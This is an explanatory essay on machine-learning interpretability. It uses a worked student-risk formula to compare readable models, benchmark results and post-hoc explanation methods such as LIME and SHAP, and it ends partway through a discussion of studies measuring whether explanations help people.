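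But Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the position does not specify how to combine these kinds of evidence or how to tell where a model stops being reliable. They mention a neural network that replaced part of a climate model and failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data. The pneumonia network is a harder case, because it was accurate on past patients and would have become dangerous only when hospitals acted on its predictions. Experts could have recognized the danger, but they first had to know what the network might have learned, and they found that out from a model they could read.

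What people need to know about a decision also depends on its purpose. Sullivan notes that a doctor can reasonably offer someone cancer screening because of local disease rates, but a judge who denied parole because of local crime rates would be treating the prisoner as a statistic. US courts have used a risk score whose formula is kept secret by the company that makes it. If a flag only prompts an email offering Ana a tutor, a wrong flag does her little harm, and a good record of past predictions may be enough. If the flag could remove her from the course, she and her teacher would need to see the formula and the numbers the system used that night.

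## When can a person follow the model itself?

Ana's teacher can check the printed formula in under a minute and just as easily see what would have changed the result. With one fewer missed assignment, Ana would have 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 points instead of 12, and the system would not flag her. Because the teacher can follow the whole model, it meets the strictest of the three levels of transparency that Lipton distinguishes.

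### Three levels of transparency

A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective. But human patience and memory are limited, so people can disagree only so much about the cut-off.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. In Ana's formula, the 3 is the number of points one missed assignment adds. If the company replaced "missed assignments" with "engagement index 14", the arithmetic would be just as easy, but the teacher would no longer know what the 3 referred to.

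*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. Suppose the company set its weights by linear regression, which finds the weights that minimize the squared errors on past records. A graph of the error for every possible set of weights is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, so anyone who repeats the training on the same records will get the same weights. Developers of deep neural networks have no such guarantee and cannot promise in advance that their training methods will work on a new problem.

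Now suppose the formula has 200 inputs, from login times to library loans. At ten seconds per term, the teacher would need more than half an hour for each student, so the formula is no longer simulatable in practice. Like the earlier thousand-term formula, it can still be decomposable, but only if every input has a plain meaning. If the college has records for only 150 past students, the guarantee about training no longer holds, because many different sets of 200 weights will fit their results perfectly and the regression has no single answer.

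A decision tree's size can grow much faster than the work of using it. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints, but any one student passes through only 20 questions. A teacher could therefore check Ana's flag without knowing how the tree treats everybody else.

### Why no type of model is readable by nature

Lipton argues that a linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The form of these models therefore doesn't guarantee that they are interpretable, although researchers often write as if it did. Linear models also tend to need inputs that developers have heavily processed by hand before they can match a neural network's accuracy. These inputs may be quantities that only the developer can explain, even when the network works on raw data that anyone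 would recognise.

Even a short formula with familiar inputs can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model predicts flu from vaccination and other facts about a person. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

Some invented figures show how this happens. Of 100 old people, 80 are vaccinated and 16 of them catch flu (20%), while 6 of the 20 unvaccinated people do (30%). Of 100 young people, 20 are vaccinated and 1 catches flu (5%), while 8 of the 80 unvaccinated people do (10%). Vaccinated people have a lower risk in both groups, so a model that includes age gives vaccination a negative weight. But in total, 17 of the 100 vaccinated people catch flu and only 14 of the 100 unvaccinated people do, so a model that leaves out age gives vaccination a positive weight, even though both models describe the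 data correctly.

The same could happen with forum posts. If struggling students post more often because they need help, posts may predict failure in a model without quiz results but success in a model with them. The teacher can read the −1 in Ana's formula, but it describes posts given the other two inputs, and it might change if the company added another.

### Models built to be read

Developers who want a readable model have to limit its size or shape. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used 216 real datasets to test 16 methods that are meant to be readable. They class linear and additive models as mainly decomposable and decision trees as mainly simulatable.

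For linear models, readability often means having few non-zero weights, according to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019). A method called the lasso does this by penalizing the total size of the weights, so an input keeps a non-zero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the penalty. On the datasets where the task was to predict a number, Billa and colleagues found that the lasso used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy. Scoring systems like Ana's go further by using small whole numbers that people can add in their heads.

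Decision trees need a depth limit. Billa and colleagues allowed at most six questions in a row, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. The usual method for building a tree chooses the best next question at each step without looking ahead. A newer method, Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, searches for the best small tree as a whole. It produced much smaller trees that were almost as accurate, but training took roughly a hundred times as long.

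A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order. A rule list for Ana's course might flag anyone who has missed three assignments and failed two quizzes, then flag anyone else who has missed five assignments, and flag no one else. The developer limits the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. A later rule applies only to students who matched none of the earlier rules, so a reader needs the first 39 rules to understand the fortieth.

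Generalised additive models keep the addition in Ana's formula but replace each weight with a curve. The first missed assignment might add 1 point, the second 2 more and the third another 6. Ana's three missed assignments would add 9 points, giving her 12 in all, as before, but if she had missed only two, her total would be 6. The teacher can look at one curve at a time because no curve depends on the other inputs. Some versions, including the widely used Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), also allow terms for pairs of inputs. Developers have to limit the number of these terms, since 200 inputs make 19,900 possible pairs.

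Additive models may still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says the shapes these methods learn for pairs of inputs are often too irregular to check against what experts know. Koike instead restricts each shape to a simple hill with sides of different steepness. On six datasets, this method was about as accurate as standard additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas propose measures of complexity that work for any type of model: how many inputs it uses, how many interact, and how many have effects that change direction, such as a risk that rises and then falls.

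### An error that a readable model exposed

The pneumonia study described earlier is the standard example of why such models are useful. A readable model showed that asthma seemed to lower patients' risk of death, but only because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively.

Ordinary testing could not have caught this. Developers usually test a model's predictions on a random part of their records that they have set aside. The asthma patients in that part had also received the extra treatment, so the dangerous pattern would have improved the test score. In an additive model, however, asthma has its own term, and a doctor who reads the terms will see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, when any doctor would expect it to raise the risk.

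The developer can then delete the asthma term, but this may not be enough. If the records also list inhaler prescriptions, the term for those may capture much of the same pattern. The doctor also has to explain the pattern, since the model shows only that asthma is associated with survival.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use readable models for serious decisions instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. One reason is that an added explanation may misdescribe the model, and a readable model doesn't need one because people can follow it directly.

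The other main reason is that readability need not reduce accuracy. Rudin calls it a "myth" that one must be traded for the other, and criticises a well-known chart of the trade-off, from the US defence programme on explainable AI, as fictional. In Rudin's view, a smooth trade-off is unusual when the inputs are meaningful. Belief in the trade-off also discourages people from trying to build readable models, and few researchers learn how to build them or have good software for it.

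Records of past cases are limited and noisy, so many quite different models usually fit them about equally well. If there are enough of these models, people can probably read some of them. This does not guarantee a readable model, and finding one may take a lot of computing, as the slow search for optimal trees shows.

The argument also implies that equally accurate formulas can disagree about a student. Suppose another formula swaps the first two weights, giving 2 points for a missed assignment and 3 for a failed quiz, and flags students at 12 points. Ana scores 6 + 6 − 1 = 11, so it does not flag her. If both formulas are right about the same number of past students, the records give the college no reason to prefer either. The teacher can see why the chosen formula flagged Ana, but cannot tell from it that an equally good one would not have flagged her.

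Lipton argues that transparent models may help win doctors' trust in the short term, but that insisting on them could hold back improvements in health care if opaque models predict better. He says people should therefore make sure that a demand for transparency is justified and isn't just an institution's bias against new methods.

### What readability costs

For several years, the evidence on tabular data tended to support Rudin's view. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new generation of additive models, and Billa and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence against the trade-off. Billa and colleagues' own benchmark cannot settle the question because it includes no opaque models.

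A larger comparison, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), does include them. The researchers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They left out images and text, datasets with fewer than 500 training cases, and tasks where the order of events matters. They tried 201 combinations of settings for most methods and repeated each test on several random splits of the data. They rated the methods with Elo, a system from chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on about 91% of datasets. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points.

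*TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, gives the leaderboard as of October 2026, with 99 entries. These are the best ratings for each type of model:

| | 2025, all datasets | 2026, all datasets | 2026, predicting a category | 2026, predicting a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best opaque model | 1,569 | 1,957 | 1,929 | 2,395 |
| EBM | 1,292 | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 919 | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

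In 2025, the best opaque model was expected to beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. By October 2026, this had risen to about 98%. The EBM had barely changed, but developers had built large neural networks, trained in advance on many tables, that use a new table's past cases to make predictions. The *TabAbax* model, which came 11th, has about 29 million parameters.

Elo measures how often a model wins, but not by how much. On average, the best model for each dataset had an error 21% lower than the EBM's and 34% lower than the linear model's. For yes-or-no predictions, the error is the chance that a model ranks a random pair of cases the wrong way round. If an EBM wrongly ranked a passing student as more at risk than a failing one in 10% of pairs, a model with a 21% lower error would do so in about 8%. Some colleges would accept the extra errors in exchange for a model they could check.

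How much the college gives up also depends on what it would use otherwise. With default settings, the EBM is rated 1,192, close to XGBoost (1,209) and LightGBM (1,184), two popular methods that add up the predictions of many small trees. A college that would have used one of these without tuning it gives up almost nothing on average by choosing the EBM.

But averages hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, a linear classifier scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, the linear classifier scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree reached 0.932. A developer who tried only the linear model there would have concluded that a readable model had to perform far worse than XGBoost.

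Additive models lose the most accuracy when the effect of one input depends on several others, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). This is one reason they are a poor choice for photographs, where a single pixel's brightness means nothing without its neighbours. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but thinks developers can still build some forms of interpretability into deep vision models without losing accuracy.

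The claim that readable models are less accurate than opaque ones therefore holds strongly for images and other raw data. For tables with meaningful columns, it now holds in most comparisons with the best opaque models, though the loss of accuracy is often modest and sometimes close to zero. Rudin's narrower claim that the loss is not *necessary* still holds.

These benchmarks split their data at random, so models score higher by using patterns like the one about asthma. Some of the opaque models' lead could therefore come from patterns no one would want to act on. Nobody checked whether people could read the EBMs, which may have used far more terms than a teacher would tolerate. A college can learn more by training both kinds of model on its own older records, testing them on last year's students, and showing the readable one to its teachers.

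### Testing whether people can follow a model

Researchers often declare a type of model interpretable and then try to improve its accuracy. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare this to saying "you'll know it when you see it", and ask whether all models of that type are equally interpretable.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, used an online survey to test whether people could follow mathematical formulas. They generated 1,000 formulas and received 334 responses to eight multiple-choice questions each, for a total of 2,672 answers. Half the questions tested simulatability. One asked which of four numbers was closest to the value of (5*x* + 1) / cos(*y* − 3.14) when *x* is 8 and *y* is 6.28 (−41). The other half tested decomposability by asking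 how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether the result always stays within limits.

The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people felt, then fitted a linear model to predict this score from the formula's features:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × components − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × non-arithmetic operations nested in one another

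A formula's components are all its variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations, such as square roots and cosines, lowered the score much more than length did. Ana's formula has 11 components, of which five are operations, so its predicted score is 79.1 − 2.2 − 2.5 = 74.4. The 200-input version has 799 components and would score far below zero, which shows only that the model does not apply to formulas of that length. Virgolin and colleagues later used the model to search for readable formulas, and ruled out any with more than 100 components as definitely not interpretable. A weighted sum like Ana's stays within that limit up to 25 inputs.

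The score is a rough guide. It explained only about half of the variation in the answers, and it combines simulatability with decomposability, although a person may manage one without the other. The researchers recruited through university departments, Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit, so many teachers and students would probably find the same formulas harder. Someone who can calculate a model's output may not make better decisions with it, so researchers have to test that separately.

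### Readers who cannot read formulas

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an interpretable model as one that its developers and experts in the field can understand directly. It treats ordinary users as a separate group, for whom the same model may remain a black box. Ana may be one of these users. If she is not used to formulas, she might think the minus sign before "forum posts" means that posting counts against her, when in fact it counts in her favour by lowering her score.

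A worked example with Ana's own numbers would clear this up, but someone would have to write it, and she would have to trust that person's arithmetic.

Ana also cannot learn from the formula how to pass the course. A few more forum posts would remove the flag, even if each one said only "thanks". Lipton describes the same problem with credit scores. The US company FICO bases its scores on a type of linear model, which it chose partly because it is interpretable. Borrowers can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before, although this makes them no more able to repay a loan.

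## Do explanations produced after the fact describe the model?

A supplier whose model is too complex to read can attach an explanation to each output. Ana's teacher might see a bar chart beside the flag, with a long bar for missed assignments and a short one for forum posts. The chart looks like it shows the weights of a readable formula, but separate software produced it after the model was trained, and its bars may not match what the model did.

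The easiest way to check such explanations is to apply them to a model whose workings we know. Suppose the company adds a rule to its formula because students who fall behind in two ways at once do especially badly:

score = 3 × missed assignments + 2 × failed quizzes − 1 × forum posts, plus 4 if the student has at least 3 missed assignments and at least 2 failed quizzes

The threshold is still 10. Ana, with three missed assignments, two failed quizzes and one post, now scores 9 + 4 − 1 + 4 = 16. Her teacher sees the explanations but not the formula.

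### Four explanations of one flag

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that builds a local surrogate, a small model that imitates the original for cases close to the one in question. The software makes altered copies of Ana's record, runs each copy through the original model, and gives more weight to copies closer to her real record. It then fits a short linear model to the results. The linear model's weights, which the software displays, describe how the original model behaves for students who resemble Ana.

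A reader can try this by hand using a reference student with one missed assignment, one failed quiz and two posts, who scores 3. Each of Ana's three values can stay the same or change to the reference student's, which makes eight records. If every change halves a record's weight, the surrogate gives 8.7 points to Ana's missed assignments, 4.7 to her failed quizzes and 1 to her posts. If every change cuts the weight to a tenth, the first two figures become 9.6 and 5.6. The model is the same in both cases, and the figures differ only because the engineer defined "close" differently. With more features, the software has to draw a random sample of altered records, which is one reason to question the explanation it produces.

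*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME surrogate involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the gap between Ana's score and a typical score, here 16 − 3 = 13 points, among her features. It uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts with the reference student, puts in Ana's values one at a time, and records how much the score rises at each step. The order matters because the 4-point bonus goes to whichever of the two features completes the pair, so SHAP averages over every order.

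| Order in which Ana's values go in | Missed assignments | Failed quizzes | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, failed, posts | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Missed, posts, failed | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Posts, missed, failed | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Failed, missed, posts | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Failed, posts, missed | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Posts, failed, missed | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **8** | **4** | **1** |

The values add up to 13, as they should. The general formula for feature *i* is:

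φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum covers every set *S* of features that does not include *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have Ana's values and the other features have the reference student's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* go in before *i*. For missed assignments, the formula gives (1/3 × 6) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 6) + (1/3 × 10) = 8.

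Three features require eight runs of the model, but twenty would require more than a million, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP by proving that only Shapley values have three properties together: they add up to the model's output, they assign zero to an absent feature, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. For example, the first surrogate above predicts 15.6 for Ana, although her score is 16.

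A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how quickly the model's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The pixels that would change the output most may not be the ones that produced it. For a student with four missed assignments and three failed quizzes, the warning model's sensitivities are 3, 2 and −1. These don't reflect the 4-point bonus in the student's score, because a slight change in either count would not remove it. A related method, integrated gradients, adds up the sensitivities along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image.

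A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Ana would have avoided the flag with one fewer missed assignment, which would have removed 3 points and the bonus from her score, leaving 9. She would also have scored 9 with one fewer failed quiz and one more post, or with seven more posts. Software such as DiCE searches for several such changes at once, favouring ones that are small but different from one another. The teacher learns which changes would have avoided the flag, but not how the model calculated the score.

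### What the 8 points leave out

Ana missed two more assignments than the reference student, and the chart attributes 8 points to missed assignments. If she had missed one fewer, the model would have given her a score of 9. But a teacher could reasonably conclude from the chart that each extra missed assignment added 4 points, so that Ana would have scored 12 and still been flagged.

The calculation of the 8 points was correct, but it averaged two situations, one in which missed assignments brought the bonus and one in which they didn't. The average cannot tell the teacher where the bonus begins. A second model makes this clearer:

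score = 4 × missed assignments + 4 × failed quizzes − 1 × forum posts − 3

This model gives Ana 16 points and the reference student 3, with the same Shapley values of 8, 4 and 1. Here, one fewer missed assignment really would leave Ana flagged, with 12 points. Nobody could tell from the three values which model the college was using.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). The result covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose values add up to the change in output and combine in a simple way when models are added together. For sufficiently flexible models, a person who uses these values to infer how the output responds to a feature may do no better than guessing. A teacher therefore can't rely on the three properties that single out SHAP to predict what would have happened to Ana. Attributions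 can still be useful to a developer who knows more about the model or asks an easier question.

The values also depend on the reference student. If we compare Ana with a student who has missed three assignments, failed one quiz and written two posts, her missed assignments get 0 points, her failed quizzes 6 and her posts 1. Both sets of figures are correct because each explains the gap between Ana and a different student. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from choices like this that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting them.

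One of these assumptions is about what it means to leave a feature out. The software can replace the feature's value with values from other students, or it can estimate the output from the remaining features. The two approaches agree only if the features are statistically independent. Suppose the college also records logins, which the model ignores, and students who miss assignments rarely log in. The first approach gives logins no credit, while the second may give them some because a low number of logins is evidence of missed assignments. But the first approach can create implausible students, such as one who never logged in but wrote forty posts, and the model's output for them may mean very little.

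### Explanations that disagree

Because of these choices, different methods often explain the same output differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

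Explanation methods also disagree on student data. For *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022), Swamy, Krco and colleagues trained neural networks to predict who would pass each of five online courses, using records of how students watched videos and answered quizzes. They used five methods to explain the predictions for 100 students in each course: LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE and another counterfactual method. In one course, the five features that each method ranked highest made a combined list of 13 different features. The list would have had five if the methods had all picked the same features, and 25 if no two methods had picked any of the same ones.

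They then compared the importance scores across all five courses. The scores clustered by method rather than by course, so the choice of method affected an explanation more than the course or its students did. The two versions of SHAP produced similar scores, as expected, and LIME's scores differed most from the rest.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A counterfactual is a changed record, and the researchers had to convert it into importance scores before they could compare it with SHAP. LIME also assigns importance to only a few features, which lowers its agreement with methods that spread importance widely. Knowing this doesn't help a teacher much, because the chart would look similar in each case.

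The group's next study, *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2022), compared LIME with SHAP on nine courses, using 110 features. It found no strong agreement between the two methods on the ten most important features, and no significant correlation between their full rankings. The methods sometimes differed on the direction of a feature's effect. In two courses, for example, SHAP treated the number of different quiz problems a student had tried as a sign of failure, while LIME treated it as neutral or as a sign of success. Teachers using the same model might therefore encourage students to try more problems or worry about those who did, depending on which method explained it.

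*GRANITE* (2026) concentrates on two causes of disagreement between methods that earlier researchers had identified: methods divide the effects of interacting features differently, and they treat correlated features differently. It proposes splitting the cases into groups in which these effects are small and explaining each group separately. For the warning model, one group could contain the students who get the bonus. Within that group every missed assignment adds exactly 3 points, so there is no interaction for the methods to divide differently. However, the teacher has to read several explanations and know which one applies.

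Explanations could also disagree even if everyone used the same method. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, studied 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Models of the same type tended to agree, while models of different types, such as tree-based and linear ones, agreed much less. These explanations may all be accurate, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But if a college chose a neural network over an equally good set of decision trees for convenience, that choice may also have determined which of Ana's habits is blamed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that even a faithful post-hoc explanation can be arbitrary.

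### Convincing explanations and correct ones

When two explanations conflict, a teacher will probably prefer the one that makes more sense. But *plausibility*, or how convincing an explanation seems to people, is separate from *faithfulness*, or how accurately it describes the model. Suppose a model flagged Ana because of a fault in the forum data. The explanation "she missed three assignments" would be plausible but unfaithful, while "the forum data are missing" would be faithful even if her teacher found it hard to believe. The same distinction applies to the reasons language models give for their own answers.

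*Trusting the Explainers* shows that an explanation's plausibility may reveal little about its faithfulness to the model. The researchers interviewed 21 university educators and showed each three unlabelled explanations for each of two courses. One came from LIME, one came from SHAP, and the third was a decoy in which the researchers had turned signs of passing into signs of failing. Asked which they trusted most, the educators chose SHAP 17 times, LIME 13 times and the decoy 12 times. Random choices would have given each about 14. Only three educators chose the same method for both courses.

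Swamy and colleagues suggest that the educators trusted explanations that fitted their existing beliefs. The evidence is mixed, because the features the educators had named as important beforehand matched their chosen explanation in only about a quarter of cases. The study was also small, and nobody knew how faithful the LIME and SHAP explanations were. The study still gives a college good reason not to test explanations by asking its staff which ones look right.

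Expert knowledge about the subject has a similar weakness. In the five-course study, the researchers checked the explanations against one course's curriculum. Week 5 built on week 4, so they expected a model of week 5 results to rely on what students had done in week 4. LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual method all picked up some of this connection but did less well on the prerequisites for week 9. As the researchers acknowledge, the network may never have used those connections. If so, an explanation that left them out would have been faithful.

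Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, argue that an explanation's accuracy should be judged against the model's internals, not human perceptions. They most trust tests that remove the features an explanation ranks highly and measure how far the prediction moves. But these tests work less well when features depend on one another. Ana's score falls by 10 if we replace her missed assignments with the reference student's, by 6 if we replace her failed quizzes, and by 1 if we replace her posts. The drops add up to 17, although the gap is 13, because the test counts the bonus twice. It puts the features in the right order here, but we cannot use its figures to check whether 8, 4 and 1 are correct.

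In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations without needing a correct one for comparison. They replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. A map that describes what the network has learned should change as a result. Maps based on plain sensitivities did change, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed until the replacement reached the layers nearest the image. They continued to outline the object in the picture, much as an edge-detection program would, although the network could no longer recognise it. In a second check, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some methods still produced maps like those for a properly trained network.

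A method that fails these checks cannot reliably show what a network has learned. A method that passes them may still be unreliable, because its map can change with the parameters and still misrepresent them. Sarpong and Commey also describe attacks that produce almost any attribution map an attacker wants while barely changing the prediction, so a supplier could present a misleading explanation as a real one.

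*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) proposes tests for whether an explanation method for text tends to favour particular words or positions. Some of the tests use artificial sequences of full stops and commas. These sequences have no ordinary meaning, so a researcher cannot mistake the method's bias for a sensible reading of the text.

### How short can an explanation be?

Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary leaves out more. Shorter summaries can also be less accurate, because they contain more statements that the original does not support. He proposes looking for the explanation that minimises a weighted sum of its length and its departure from the network. LIME already does roughly this, since it penalises a surrogate for both its errors and its complexity.

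The warning model shows what the trade-off looks like. Take the eight records from before, give them equal weight, and find the best surrogate of each length:

| What the explanation includes | Largest error in the score |
|---|---|
| Missed assignments | 3.5 points |
| Missed assignments and failed quizzes | 1.5 points |
| All three features | 1 point |
| All three features and the bonus rule | 0 points |

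In this case one extra rule removes all the error, and most teachers would gladly read it. A large network might need thousands of extra rules. Søgaard's proposal leaves open how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation, which depends on who will read the explanation and what they will do after reading it.

Rudin objects that any explanation that is not completely faithful must be wrong about the model somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. For example, for a student with three missed assignments, one failed quiz and two posts, the three-feature surrogate in the table predicts 10 points and a flag, but the model gives 9 and no flag. Rudin adds that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Afroogh and colleagues extend the objection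 to the whole field. They argue that an explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if it were known to be faithful, the model would no longer be a black box.

The usual reply is that every useful explanation simplifies. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted from the start that complete faithfulness is often impossible, but gave an example of how useful a partial explanation can be. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. This partial explanation was enough for the developers to see that the classifier would fail on posts from elsewhere, and they could confirm the problem by looking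 at the data.

But an explanation can leave out almost everything about a model and still be entirely true. "With one fewer missed assignment, the model would not have flagged Ana" is an example, and the supplier can check it with a single run. Rudin's objection has little force against a statement like this. The dilemma has little force either, because it assumes that an explanation is a second model standing in for the first. Rudin's objection has much more force against a surrogate or a bar chart that people use to predict what the model would do, because they cannot see where the simplification turns into an error.

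Who is harmed by a mistake also matters. A developer can treat a LIME chart as a lead and investigate further, so a wrong one wastes an afternoon. Ana can't investigate, so if a wrong chart persuades her that one more assignment would have made no difference, she may not ask for an extension on the next one.

Researchers who work with student data increasingly agree with Rudin about the problem but not the solution. Swamy, Frej and Käser want to keep neural networks but redesign them. One of their proposals, InterpretCC, selects a few features or groups of features for each student and predicts from those alone. After finding that post-hoc methods systematically disagree, Swamy (2025) develops this approach further in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*. With such a network, Ana's teacher can be certain which features were used for her prediction. The network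 may still combine them in a way nobody can follow, so the teacher would know that the prediction depended on missed assignments and failed quizzes, but not that the two together lowered it by an extra 4 points.

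## When has a person understood what a system has learned?

Even a faithful explanation may teach Ana's teacher nothing. We can test this by letting the teacher study the explanation, taking it away, and asking which of next term's students are likely to fail. In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, included a test like this in his highest standard for learning systems.

### Michie's three criteria

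A system meets Michie's weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also puts what it has learned into symbols, such as written rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must teach those rules to a person, who then does better than someone who has studied only the training data. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) equates this last criterion with comprehensibility.

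Doran and colleagues set an easier test for comprehensible systems, which only have to emit symbols, whether or not these improve the user's performance. The network that puts "missed assignments, failed quizzes" beside Ana's flag already passes. To show that the same network is ultra-strong, the supplier would have to test whether those words improve teachers' performance. They might not, because every teacher may already know that missed assignments are a bad sign.

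Michie's criterion is also more relaxed in one respect. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* that it allows any kind of internal model, provided that the system can communicate what it has learned in a form people can understand. A black box could therefore be ultra-strong, and a printed formula could fail if nobody learned anything from it. The explanation wouldn't have to be faithful to the system either. If a chart misdescribed the network but happened to be right about students, teachers who studied it would still make better predictions.

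### Turning understanding into a number

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, defined Michie's idea in a way that researchers could measure. The comprehensibility of a rule or program *P* for a group of people *S*, written C(*S*, *P*), is the average accuracy with which they classify new, randomly chosen cases after studying *P* briefly and without looking at it again. The inspection time, T(*S*, *P*), is the average time they spend studying *P* before they start classifying. If teachers reach the same accuracy after studying one rule for a minute and another for ten, the two rules have the same comprehensibility but different inspection times.

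Accuracy after an explanation doesn't tell us whether the explanation helped, since people might have done just as well without it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, therefore subtract the accuracy of people who learn from examples alone:

E_ex = C_ex − C

C_ex is people's average accuracy on new cases after they have studied an explanation of what the system learned from a set of examples, and C is their average accuracy after studying only the examples. The explanatory effect, E_ex, is C_ex minus C. An explanation is beneficial if this effect is above zero and harmful if it is below.

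Suppose the college tests three similar groups of teachers (the figures here are invented). Teachers who study only past records classify 62% of new students correctly. Teachers who study a short rule classify 85% correctly, so the rule's explanatory effect is +23 percentage points. Teachers who study a list of 60 rules classify only 55% correctly, an effect of −7 points, even though every rule on the list may be correct.

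The effect measures how much people gain, which isn't the same as how much they understand. If experienced teachers classify 85% of students correctly both before and after reading the short rule, its effect on them is zero, even if they understand every word.

The condition that people may not look again also matters, because a teacher with the list on a screen might easily find and follow the rule that applies to Ana, as with the large decision tree discussed earlier. The 55% reflects what teachers could absorb and remember, whereas simulatability concerns what they can work out with the model in front of them.

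If the short rule is right about only 90% of real students, a teacher who applies it perfectly will score 100% when we compare the answers with the rule, but 90% when we compare them with what happened to the students. The two scores were the same in the experiments below because they used games and puzzles in which the learned rules were exactly right.

### Rules that helped and rules that did harm

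In 2018 experiments, Muggleton and colleagues tested people on rules from inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and background facts. One such rule is that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y. In the main test, people who saw only examples couldn't work out the relation, but people who saw the learned rule could apply it to new cases. Ai and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The test showed that some ideas are hard for people to discover but easy to use once stated, though it didn't show how common such ideas are. The experiments also found that comprehension depended on a rule's complexity and on whether it contained intermediate concepts without meaningful names.

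Ai and colleagues then looked for explanations that made people perform worse. They first tested undergraduates, German middle-school students and online workers on noughts and crosses, but found no consistent effect. They thought that the adults knew the game too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the children, so they disguised the game as the Island Game. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins are exactly equivalent to those in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

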